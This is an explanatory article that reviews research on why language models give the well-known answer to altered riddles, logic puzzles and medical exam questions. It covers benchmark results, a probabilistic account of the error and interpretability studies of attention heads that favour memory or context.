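# How to make language models respond to changed details in familiar scenarios

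## What does it mean for a language model to miss a changed detail?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can usually answer well-known riddles, exam questions and moral dilemmas. Most of these appear many times in the models' training text. When someone changes a detail so that the well-known answer no longer fits, a model often gives that answer anyway.

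The usual example is the surgeon riddle from the 1970s. A boy and his father are in a car crash. The boy arrives at the hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The surgeon is his mother, and the riddle works because many people picture a surgeon as a man. If the story is changed to state outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, there is nothing left to solve, but some models still answer that the surgeon is his mother.

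### The Mount Sinai study

That result comes from *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, a paper in npj Digital Medicine that Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, publicised in July 2025. Shelly Soffer, Vera Sorin, Girish Nadkarni and Eyal Klang gave several commercial models lateral-thinking puzzles and well-known medical ethics cases, with small changes to each. In one ethics case, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. The researchers rewrote it so that the parents had already agreed, but many models still recommended overriding a refusal that the parents had not made.

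The transfusion case matters more than the riddle because a hospital might put such a question to a model. But the study gives little evidence of how common the error is. Mount Sinai reports that "some" models failed on the surgeon riddle and "many" on the transfusion case, without giving rates, and the researchers planned to test a wider range of clinical examples. Their explanation draws on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. This is an analogy with human psychology, and wrong answers alone cannot show that anything similar happens inside a model. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found the failure in models newer than those of 2025, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

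The wrong answer can also differ from the original riddle's answer. The programmer Simon Willison tried a shorter version of the riddle, by Riley Goodside, on Claude Sonnet 4. This version begins "The emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" and asks how he can call the boy his son. Willison (2025) reports in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that the model answered that the boy must have two fathers. The model no longer said the surgeon was the boy's mother, but it still answered as if the question had a twist.

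### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model generates text by using the text so far to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, which are billions of numbers inside it. According to *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology*, sequences that are common in the training text receive higher probabilities. A model that saw the surgeon riddle many times in training will therefore tend to rate "the mother" as a likely continuation of anything that closely resembles the riddle.

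A language model bases each prediction on stored knowledge and context. Stored knowledge, which researchers call parametric knowledge, is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights. The context is the text the model receives at the time of use, including the question and any accompanying documents. The two usually agree. A knowledge conflict arises when they disagree, as when a user supplies this year's medical guideline to a model whose training text contained last year's. The altered riddle is a similar case, except that the stored knowledge is still correct for the original riddle.

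After training a model to predict ordinary text, developers train it further with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. This working often helps the model notice a changed detail, but *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models that start from the altered question and drift back to the usual solution as the working gets longer.

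### Originals, variants and minimal pairs

An original is the well-known version of a problem or scenario, which the model has probably seen in training. A variant is the original with one or a few details changed. The familiar answer fits the original, but a model may repeat it for the variant. An original and a variant that differ in as few words as possible form a minimal pair. Minimal pairs are useful because any difference between a model's two answers must come from those few words. The table shows four originals with their variants. The cowboy example is from Fascendini and colleagues, and the chameleon example is from Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*.

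| Original | Variant | Familiar answer | Right answer to the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon calls an injured boy "my son"; his father was in the crash too | The story states that the surgeon is the boy's father | The surgeon is his mother | The surgeon is his father |
| Parents refuse a transfusion for their child | The parents have agreed to it | Override the refusal | There is no refusal to override |
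| A cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday | He leaves on Monday | Friday is the horse | Three days after Friday is Monday |
| Can 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons all end up one colour? | 15 purple, 15 yellow, 17 maroon | No | Yes |

In the chameleon puzzle, when two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Each meeting therefore lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, so the gap between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the other two colours must both reach zero, which is possible only if the gap between them was a multiple of three at the start. With 13, 15 and 17 the gaps are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can never all be one colour. Changing the 13 to 15 makes the puzzle easy, because the purple and yellow chameleons can then pair off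 until every chameleon is maroon.

Another way to edit an exam question is to keep the case and change the answer options. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes how researchers led by Suhana Bedi took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether this was the only correct choice, and 68 questions passed. A model that has learned a question together with its answer can no longer choose that answer.

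### Sensitivity and invariance

A model that responds well to variants changes its answer when a relevant detail changes (sensitivity) and keeps its answer when only irrelevant details change (invariance). Improving one can easily make the other worse.

If a developer trains a model on thousands of pairs like the chameleons, in which a small edit always reverses the answer, the model may learn to work with the numbers. It may also learn a simpler rule, that a familiar problem with an unfamiliar word in it never has the familiar answer. This model might then see an exam question about a newborn boy with an injured collarbone, rewritten so that the baby is a girl. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), a test for bias in medical answers, contains gender swaps of this kind. The treatment should stay the same, but a model that learned the simpler rule might change it. Training would then have increased the model's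 sensitivity to changed details but reduced its invariance to irrelevant ones.

A developer who instead wants steady answers might train a model on many rewordings of each problem, with new names and settings but the same answer every time. If the model learns from this that small differences never matter, it will treat a change from 13 purple chameleons to 15 as one more rewording and repeat "no" with greater confidence than before.

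No list of important words could determine in advance which details matter. The patient's sex is irrelevant in the collarbone case, but the answer to the riddle depends on the surgeon's sex. Even experts' edits can be debatable. *MEDEQUALQA* also removes clinical findings that its designers marked as critical. One version of the collarbone case drops the word "tenderness" but still mentions an x-ray that confirms the diagnosis, so it is doubtful whether the treatment should change.

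The experiment by Fascendini and colleagues illustrates leaning too far in either direction. They gave nine models and 100 people 30 riddles and 30 matching variants. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the variants, while the people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. Overall, both groups got about two thirds right. So a remedy that made models take every question literally would raise their score on variants but might well leave them no better overall. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining participants had no familiar answer to fall back on. The models also ran without extended reasoning.

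### Errors that look similar

A model can get a variant wrong for several reasons, which call for different fixes. Sometimes it lacks a fact. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* explains that a model's knowledge is typically limited to its training data, which may be out of date, and that the model may make up something plausible, which researchers call a hallucination. Supplying the missing fact can help in such cases, but not with the surgeon question, which already contains the fact that settles it.

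Another possibility is that the model cannot do the reasoning. Malek and colleagues tested this by writing a third version of 64 of their puzzles that kept the variant's logic but changed the setting so it no longer resembled the original. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third. Every model did better on these disguised versions than on the variants, so the models could do the reasoning at least some of the time, and some of their failures came from the variant's resemblance to a puzzle they had learned. But resemblance does not explain every failure, since a model can fail on the disguised version too.

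Models also change their answers when a question is merely reworded, which is a failure of invariance. Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that a model's moral judgements depend heavily on the form of the prompt and how the options are presented. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, saw accuracy on a simple problem swing from almost zero to almost one under changes that left its structure alone. The same model can overreact to rewording and still miss the changed detail in the surgeon example, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix that failure by making models more responsive to wording in general.

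A model may also simply misread the changed detail. Jang and colleagues argue that the failure they study, reasoning rigidity, is different because the model registers the changed condition and then overrides it. In one of their puzzles, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and computed the Fibonacci sequence, in which each month's number of pairs is the sum of the previous two months' numbers. In another, the prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic exercise in moving discs between pegs, and the model treated the statement as a typing error.

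To separate overriding from misreading, Jang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether the changed condition appeared in the first 15 paragraphs of the working. They then calculated accuracy on the attempts that passed. This filter is reasonable, though a condition can appear in the working without having much influence on what follows.

### Where a remedy can act

A remedy can change the context or the weights, and Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, seems to have tried both. Every conversation in its apps starts with a system prompt, which supplies information such as the date and encourages certain behaviour, as Anthropic's *System prompts* explains. Willison notes that the system prompt for Claude 3.7 included an instruction to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word before solving it, in case the puzzle was a new variant. Claude 4's prompt omitted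 this instruction. A 2025 blog post, *comparing system prompts across claude versions*, infers that Anthropic had moved such fixes into training. That fits the new model's success at counting the letters in "strawberry", an old weakness, without help from the prompt. It fits the surgeon puzzle badly, because Claude Sonnet 4 failed on Goodside's version both without the old instruction and after Willison restored it.

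Better prompts ask the model to restate the premises or check for changes. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found in *PHANTOM RECALL* that structured prompts help on altered puzzles, but models still do worse on them than on the originals. Longer reasoning lets a model work through the details before it answers, but it may also return to the old solution along the way. Counterfactual data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples with different correct answers, so that the familiar wording no longer reliably predicts the familiar answer. Training on varied instructions pairs similar inputs with many different tasks, so the model has to use the instruction to respond correctly. Other methods make the model rely more on the context when it conflicts with stored knowledge, either through training or by adjusting the output probabilities as the model writes. Reinforcement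 learning rewards attempts that answer the variant correctly, but the model must already produce some for this to work.

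## How is the failure measured, and how often do recent models show it?

Most researchers measure the failure with a paired test, in which they give a model the original problems and their variants in separate conversations. If the model solves 85 of 100 originals and 50 of the 100 variants, the gap is 35 percentage points.

A gap like this can have several causes. The variants may be harder or badly worded, or the model may make mistakes on them unrelated to the original. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test with paired clinical cases, addresses part of this problem by taking only the pairs in which the model got the original right and measuring how often it gave the same answer to the variant. A model that solves 80 originals and repeats the familiar answer for 30 of the matching variants has a rate of 30/80, or 37.5%. Other wrong answers to the variants do not count towards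 the 30.

This leaves open whether the model could have solved the variant under any wording. Malek and colleagues address that with disguised versions, in which football fans replace chameleons. Researchers can also test whether a model has memorised an original by giving it the opening words and asking for the rest. They can give people the variants to check that the right answers are clear.

Tests for this failure predate today's models. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on "counterfactual" tasks, which keep a familiar task but change its rules. *Misguided Attention* (2024), by the GitHub user cpldcpu, collects slightly altered riddles, paradoxes and thought experiments. In one of them, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead. The collection's stated standard is that a model should solve each problem as written, though that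 standard is open to dispute.

### Puzzles made easy on purpose

Malek and colleagues edited 97 well-known logic puzzles and brainteasers by hand to remove the difficulty, and called the results "unpuzzles". In one original puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens them all, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one, and so on. The ten lockers with square numbers end up open. The variant stops after the second person, so 50 are open. One of Google's Gemini models answered ten for both versions.

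The table gives the percentage of right answers for six of the models, in order of age. The first two score columns cover all 97 puzzles, and the last two cover the 64 that also have a disguised version.

| Model and date of version | Originals (97) | Variants (97) | Variants (64) | Disguised versions (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |
| o1, December 2024 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
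| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o3, April 2025 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |

All ten models that took the full set did worse on the variants than on the originals, although the variants are much easier. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest gap, scoring 79.4% on the originals and 17.5% on the variants. OpenAI's o3 had the smallest, about 13 points. Reasoning models generally did better than the others, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest on the originals, still lost 31 points. All of these models are now old, and even o3 was about 20 months old in December 2026.

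All nine models in this part of the experiment scored higher on the disguised versions, by between 5 points for o3 and 19 for GPT-4o. Five points is only about three of the 64 puzzles, so the result for o3 alone means little, but the improvement across all nine models is more convincing. However, o1 still failed on 41% of the disguised versions, which are supposed to be trivial, so many of its errors on the variants probably have some other cause.

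The way Malek and colleagues chose their questions also makes the gap look larger. They told the people writing variants to check that large models got each one wrong, and to try again if the models did not. But they had o1 or a Gemini Flash model write each disguised version, and kept it only if the same model could then solve it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote none of the disguised versions and still did better on them, so the effect is probably real. However, a question that o1 can solve may be easier for other models too, which would explain some of the improvement. The 40% of variants that o1 got wrong is also not an estimate of how often it would miss a changed detail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately looked for changes that models miss.

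Four people also read the models' solutions and noted any material that came from the original puzzle and did not belong in the answer to the variant. They found some in 38 of o1's 97 solutions and in 76 of GPT-4o's. In 22 cases, o1 reproduced the original solution almost in full and reached a wrong answer. One of these was a variant of the "Linda problem", which describes a politically active philosophy graduate and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. The right answer to the original is a bank teller, because adding a condition can never make something more likely. The variant states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. o1 answered that she is more likely to be a bank teller, and explained the rule about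 adding conditions.

Six of o1's 38 affected solutions had the right final answer, including its solution to the chameleon puzzle. There, o1 worked through the argument about remainders that the original puzzle needs, found no contradiction, and concluded that the chameleons could all become one colour. It never mentioned that the 15 purple and 15 yellow ones can simply pair off. A test that scores only final answers would count all six solutions as correct.

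### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), Fascendini and colleagues tested newer models on riddles whose variants have a literal answer. They asked each of the nine models every question ten times, for a total of 5,400 responses, and requested one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Results differed greatly between models, which the overall averages don't show.

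| Model | Originals recalled almost word for word (%) | Right on originals (%) | Right on variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
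| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on the originals and the worst on the variants. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as good on the originals and scored only ten points lower on the variants. Excluding Gemini lowers the average on variants from 50.7% to about 46%. As expected, the models treated the question as having a trick in most of their wrong answers to variants (90.8%).

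The first column of figures comes from a memorisation check. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They measured recall by how closely the continuation matched the real text, then compared it with the model's accuracy on the same riddle and on its variant. With each increase of one standard deviation in recall, the odds of a right answer were multiplied by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the variant. For a model that started with an even chance on both, one such increase would correspond to a 59% chance on the original and a 43% chance on the variant.

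Models are more likely to get a riddle's variant wrong when they know the original well. This is a correlation, and riddles that are common online may differ from obscure ones in other ways, though the analysis accounts for differences in difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but still got 86% of the variants right, so a model can evidently know the familiar answer without using it.

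The models ran with extended reasoning off and were asked for a one-sentence explanation, which left them little room to work through the problem. The scores therefore describe models that answer almost immediately, and do not measure how GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 would do with time to think. The puzzle sets PHANTOM RECALL and ReasoningTrap offer some evidence on that question.

Each human participant answered six questions on paper, with no time limit. They usually answered the variants correctly and looked for a trick in only 11.6% of them, which suggests that most variants have clear answers. A few allow more than one answer, such as "It belongs to you but no one else uses it", for which the suggested answer is a toothbrush. Fascendini and colleagues accepted alternative answers that made sense, and found the same pattern when they accepted only the intended ones.

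The human scores are weaker evidence of resistance to a familiar answer, because hardly anyone seems to have known the riddles. Fascendini and colleagues had to drop only eight of 600 human answers for familiarity with the riddle. People who know the original can fail much as the models do. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes the "Moses illusion", in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Early or small language models often gave the same answer.

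### Clinical questions

Riddles are a convenient test, but a chatbot that misreads one is unlikely to harm anyone. Three studies use medical questions instead, each with a different design.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers". They tested six models on the 68 approved questions in March and April 2025, prompting each to reason step by step. Every model did worse on the altered questions.

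| Model | Original options (%) | Altered options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65 | 83.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59 | 79.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24 | 61.76 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65 | 58.82 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29 | 48.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88 | 42.65 |

The drop was smallest for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning, because the medicine in the question has not changed, but it could have other causes. Recognising a right answer is easier than ruling out every wrong one, for people as well as models, and a model might avoid "None of the other answers" because such options are seldom correct. The study has no human scores on the altered questions and no comparison with new questions written so that the same option is correct. Without at least one of these, it is hard to tell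 how much of the drop comes from losing a memorised answer.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, or M-ARC, a set of 100 new questions that set up a common medical pattern and then block it. In one question, a patient is taking a drug that prevents clotting, which would normally raise concern about a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain. GPT-4o still answered that a bleed was possible. Another question concerns a blood pressure measurement in an amputated limb. o1 answered that the pressure should be measured again and falsely claimed that special cuffs exist for the forehead.

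Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. Kim and colleagues also asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and found that models often gave the same answer even when it was wrong, so consistency is a poor guide to whether a model's answer reflects the unusual detail.

M-ARC has no paired originals, so its scores don't separate the difficulty caused by the familiar pattern from the difficulty caused by the strangeness of the cases. Kim and colleagues tried to rule out missing knowledge by keeping only questions that at least two of three physicians thought reasonable for a new medical graduate, but they acknowledge that this review does not prove that the questions measure inflexibility. The models date from around the end of 2024, so they were about two years old by December 2026.

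*MedEinst* is much larger, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Chen and colleagues started from cases in which two diagnoses had almost the same probability. A language model then replaced the findings that pointed to one disease with findings that pointed to the other. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly, but in 51.9% of those pairs it repeated that diagnosis for the variant. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.9% of the pairs whose original it had diagnosed correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43.0%.

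The figures do not quite support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models are more prone to this error because they have learned the usual patterns better. GPT-5 was right on both cases in 15.8% of pairs, which is low but better than any other model working on its own. A model can also repeat its first diagnosis because it cannot tell the two diseases apart, not because it is fixed on that diagnosis. If it always names the more common disease, it will get some originals right by luck and all of their variants wrong. With only about half the originals right, this may account for much of the result. A further test that asks the model to explain how the two diseases differ would help to separate fixation from ignorance.

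### Could the variant be a misprint?

Someone who types a famous riddle with one word wrong usually wants the answer to the original riddle, so a model that gives that answer may be doing what most users would want, just as a search engine corrects a misspelt name. If so, some of the answers these tests count as errors are sensible readings of an odd question.

The objection is strongest against the smallest edits. The chameleon variant changes the number 13 to 15, right before another 15, which looks exactly like a copying mistake. This is awkward for test designers because the minimal pairs that give the clearest evidence also contain the variants easiest to mistake for accidental errors.

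Disguised versions do not help here, because a model that corrects apparent misprints would also do better on a question with no famous original to correct it to. The memorisation check does not help either, since a model would presumably correct a riddle more readily the more thoroughly it had memorised the original. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is reasonable when nearly every riddle in the training text has one. They reply that the models are still not checking whether the question needs a trick. That description seems right, but it does not settle whether the answer was a bad one to give.

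A change that makes a puzzle fit together is some evidence that the writer intended it. In Fascendini and colleagues' version of the cowboy riddle, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. If the writer had typed the wrong day by accident, only one of the six other days would have made the story work. Other variants in the set differ too much from the originals to be slips. In one original, three girls share one umbrella and stay dry because it is not raining. In the variant, they have three umbrellas and the walk is "rainy". Comparing scores on variants like this one with scores on one-word changes would test the objection directly.

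The change in Riley Goodside's surgeon question is clearly deliberate, since nobody writes "emphatically male" by accident. Jang and colleagues also deliberately labelled their puzzle as not being the Tower of Hanoi, but the model dismissed the label as a typing error. Models evidently do sometimes treat a change as a misprint, though doing so was plainly unreasonable in that case.

Another approach is to use questions that leave a model nothing to correct. The altered questions of Bedi and colleagues no longer offer the familiar answer, so a model could not give it even if it suspected a mistake. The cases in *MedEinst* are not famous texts, so different symptoms simply describe a different patient. These two designs meet the misprint objection best, although they have the other weaknesses described above. Suspecting a misprint is also less of an excuse in medicine, because a doctor who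 thinks a record contains an error should ask about it, and certainly should not treat the patient for what the record usually says.

Ambiguous wording causes a similar problem. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), which tests models on altered school-level problems, reports that o1 fell from 85% on the originals to 31% on the variants, and DeepSeek-R1 from 86% to 19%. One variant has two cars "traveling in opposite directions". GPT-4.5's response included another possible reading, in which the cars drive towards each other from opposite sides. The researchers responded by testing a more explicit wording, which is a sensible precaution for any variant that a model gets wrong.

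The answers a model is allowed to give also matter. A helpful person who suspected a misprint would say so, and might answer both versions. Fascendini and colleagues asked for one definitive answer, and their grading instructions marked a response with more than one answer as wrong, so a model had no good way to do this. A fairer test would give credit for pointing out the change, and might also show how often models are correcting a suspected mistake. In the Linda problem, o1 called the question a version of a well-known problem, listed the options from the classic form and answered those. It did not suggest that the user had made an error.

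### Evidence from newer models

The newest models in *The Riddle Riddle* are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026. None of these studies includes GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The nearest evidence about a later model comes from *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (2026). Couch and Altman, who develop data-analysis software at Posit, secretly altered well-known datasets so that a graph of the data no longer showed the usual trend. They then asked models to plot the data and describe the result.

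This is close to a paired test, with the usual trend as the familiar answer. Couch and Altman also used data with meaningless column names to check that the models could read a graph at all. In the first round, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 correctly described 67% to 85% of those graphs, but well under 20% of the graphs of altered well-known data. The misprint objection is weak here because a model that suspected an error could have described the graph's trend, as the task required, and then questioned it.

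The best score on the altered datasets has since risen quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, scored 9%, and GPT-5.2, released that December, scored 33%. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 67% in May 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 73% in June. In most of Fable 5's failures, a biology safety filter had passed the request to an older model, so Fable 5 would probably have scored higher without the filter. Couch and Altman expect a human data scientist would get nearly everything right.

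Together with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86% on riddle variants, this makes it likely that the rates from 2024 and 2025 are too high for the best models of late 2026. It is hard to say by how much, because graphs differ from riddles and the newer models may have seen the test in training. Couch and Altman also used short, tidy conversations. They still find that the most capable models struggle to notice unexpected data in long working sessions with many earlier steps and a lot of irrelevant text.

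## Why do models fall back on the familiar answer?

A language model first learns to predict the next word of Internet text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that this training leaves the model biased towards common answers in whatever it does later, even in tasks where an answer's frequency should not matter.

The rot-13 cipher shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so every message has exactly one correct decoding. Even so, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. In one answer, it changed the odd name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". When asked to reverse a list of words, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

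The explanation uses Bayes' rule. A model has to find the output that is most probable given the input, and this probability is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

The second factor is how common the output is in general. In a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every output except the right one, which would make the second irrelevant. But a neural network only estimates the first factor, and its estimates are rarely exactly zero. Several outputs therefore remain possible, and the second factor gives the common ones an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave much like a system that calculates these two factors, not that it does calculate them.

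The researchers chose the test sentences themselves and kept the task the same, so the effect of the answer's probability is an experimental result. They also found that models do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, but this evidence is correlational. Rot-13 is about 60 times more common online than rot-2, which moves letters two places, and GPT-4 decodes it much better. Showing that frequency causes this difference would require changing how often each cipher appears in the training text.

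Models do not always fall back on the familiar answer when a task is rare. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the formula changed to 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6, which is neither the correct answer, 490.2, nor the Fahrenheit answer, 622.4.

The extra training that reasoning models receive did not fully remove this bias from an early version of OpenAI's o1. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on that model in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The rarity of the task mattered much less than in the earlier tests. o1 made acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against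 100%), though it wrote far more working for the unusual version. On harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i", it did better at the common task (alphabetical order) than the rare one (reverse order).

McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1's reasoning may drift towards common text, or that the model may select a line of reasoning because it ends in a plausible-looking answer. They could not check either idea because OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden.

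### The argument as odds

The same reasoning applies to a variant of a famous riddle, and it is easiest to follow as odds:

odds after the change = prior odds × weight of the changed words.

The prior odds measure how strongly the rest of the question favours the familiar answer over the right one. The weight of the changed words measures how much more likely they are to appear in a text with one answer than in a text with the other.

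Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior favours the familiar answer 99 to 1 and the changed word favours the other answer 20 to 1. The odds are then 99 to 20, or about 5 to 1, for the familiar answer, giving it a probability of 83%. A model that always picks the most probable answer will get this variant wrong every time, while one that picks at random according to the probabilities will get it right about one time in six.

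The model in this example does take the changed word into account. From even odds, that clue would make the right answer 95% likely, but against this prior it would need a weight of more than 99 to make the right answer more likely than the familiar one. The example also fits the finding by Malek and colleagues that models do better on disguised versions. If a new setting cut the prior to 2 to 1, the same clue would make the right answer about 91% likely.

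A plausible reason the changed word has a weight of only 20, even though it logically settles the question, is that the training text contains misprints and loose retellings in which the usual answer follows slightly wrong wording. A model that learned from such text would treat one changed word as weak evidence.

### Memory heads and context heads

Other researchers have looked inside the network for the two sides of this contest. Today's language models are mostly transformers, which process text in a series of layers and represent each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers. An attention head is a small component that moves information between these lists. For the current word, it calculates a score for each word so far and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then adds information from those words to the current word's list, in proportion to their weights. After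 the last layer, that list determines the probabilities for the next word. A typical model has hundreds of attention heads or more.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts that state a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital. The model can give the remembered answer (Warsaw) or the one stated in the prompt (London). Because each head adds its contribution to the final list, they could calculate how far each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, raised one city's score relative to the other's. They used the term "memory heads" for those that consistently favoured the remembered answer and "in-context heads" for those that favoured the stated one.

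They then multiplied the information that one memory head passed on by −0.7 while the model was running, so that the head lowered the score of the remembered answer instead of raising it. Across 62,992 prompts, the share of given answers rose from 26% to 86%, and the share of remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%. This intervention shows that the head influences the answer in this task. Strengthening an in-context head raised the share of given answers by only about 12 percentage points.

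The result did not carry over to other kinds of fact. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on false statements about subjects such as companies and people, the model gave the remembered answer less often, but it also gave the answer from the context less often and produced more answers that were neither. The head mainly promoted geographical words, so it may be closer to a component for recalling places than to a general switch between stored knowledge and context.

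Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found heads with these opposite effects in the later layers and removed several at a time. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the use of remembered capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the use of capitals given in the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. The two kinds of head therefore seem to have fairly separate roles.

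Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that the division depends on the prompt. They used a set of conflicts, now known as ParaConflict, in which the false claim appears either as a single sentence or as a coherent passage that argues for it. In Gemma-2b, they picked the four attention heads whose removal most increased the probability of the answer given in the prompt when the claim was a single sentence. When the claim was a coherent passage, removing two of those heads lowered that probability instead. For one of the two, removal raised the probability by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage.

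Removing several useful heads together could also undo some of the benefit. With the coherent passage, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Changing the best head raised this to 0.12 and changing the best three raised it to 0.24, but changing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues' explanation is that each head works on the output of earlier layers, so altering an early head can change what a later one does. "Memory head" therefore describes what a head does on a certain kind of prompt, which complicates any attempt to steer a model by adjusting its heads.

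In all of these experiments, changing the network changed the answer, which is good evidence about causes. But the experiments used small models and single facts, mostly about capital cities, so they do not establish that similar heads produce "the mother" in the surgeon riddle, where the familiar answer belongs to a whole story.

### Which remembered facts win?

Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and city appeared in the Pythia models' training text. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave its real capital despite the false statement. They also gave the real capital more often as model size increased, first for the most frequently mentioned countries and then for rarer ones.

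A third result is harder to reconcile with the argument about common outputs. Yu and colleagues found that models accepted obscure cities such as Palikir as false capitals more readily than Beijing. If common answers had an advantage, models should accept well-known cities more readily. Perhaps models link Beijing so strongly to China that it seems a poor fit for any other country, but the counts alone are not enough to establish this.

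Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the experiment on 31 models in September 2026 (*Memory vs. Context?*) and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models again tended to favour stored knowledge. The effect of frequency appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. These two models may have been trained on so much text that they learned even rarely mentioned countries well. Or the frequency measure may have been a poor fit, because the researchers did not have most of the models' training data and estimated frequency from a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia.

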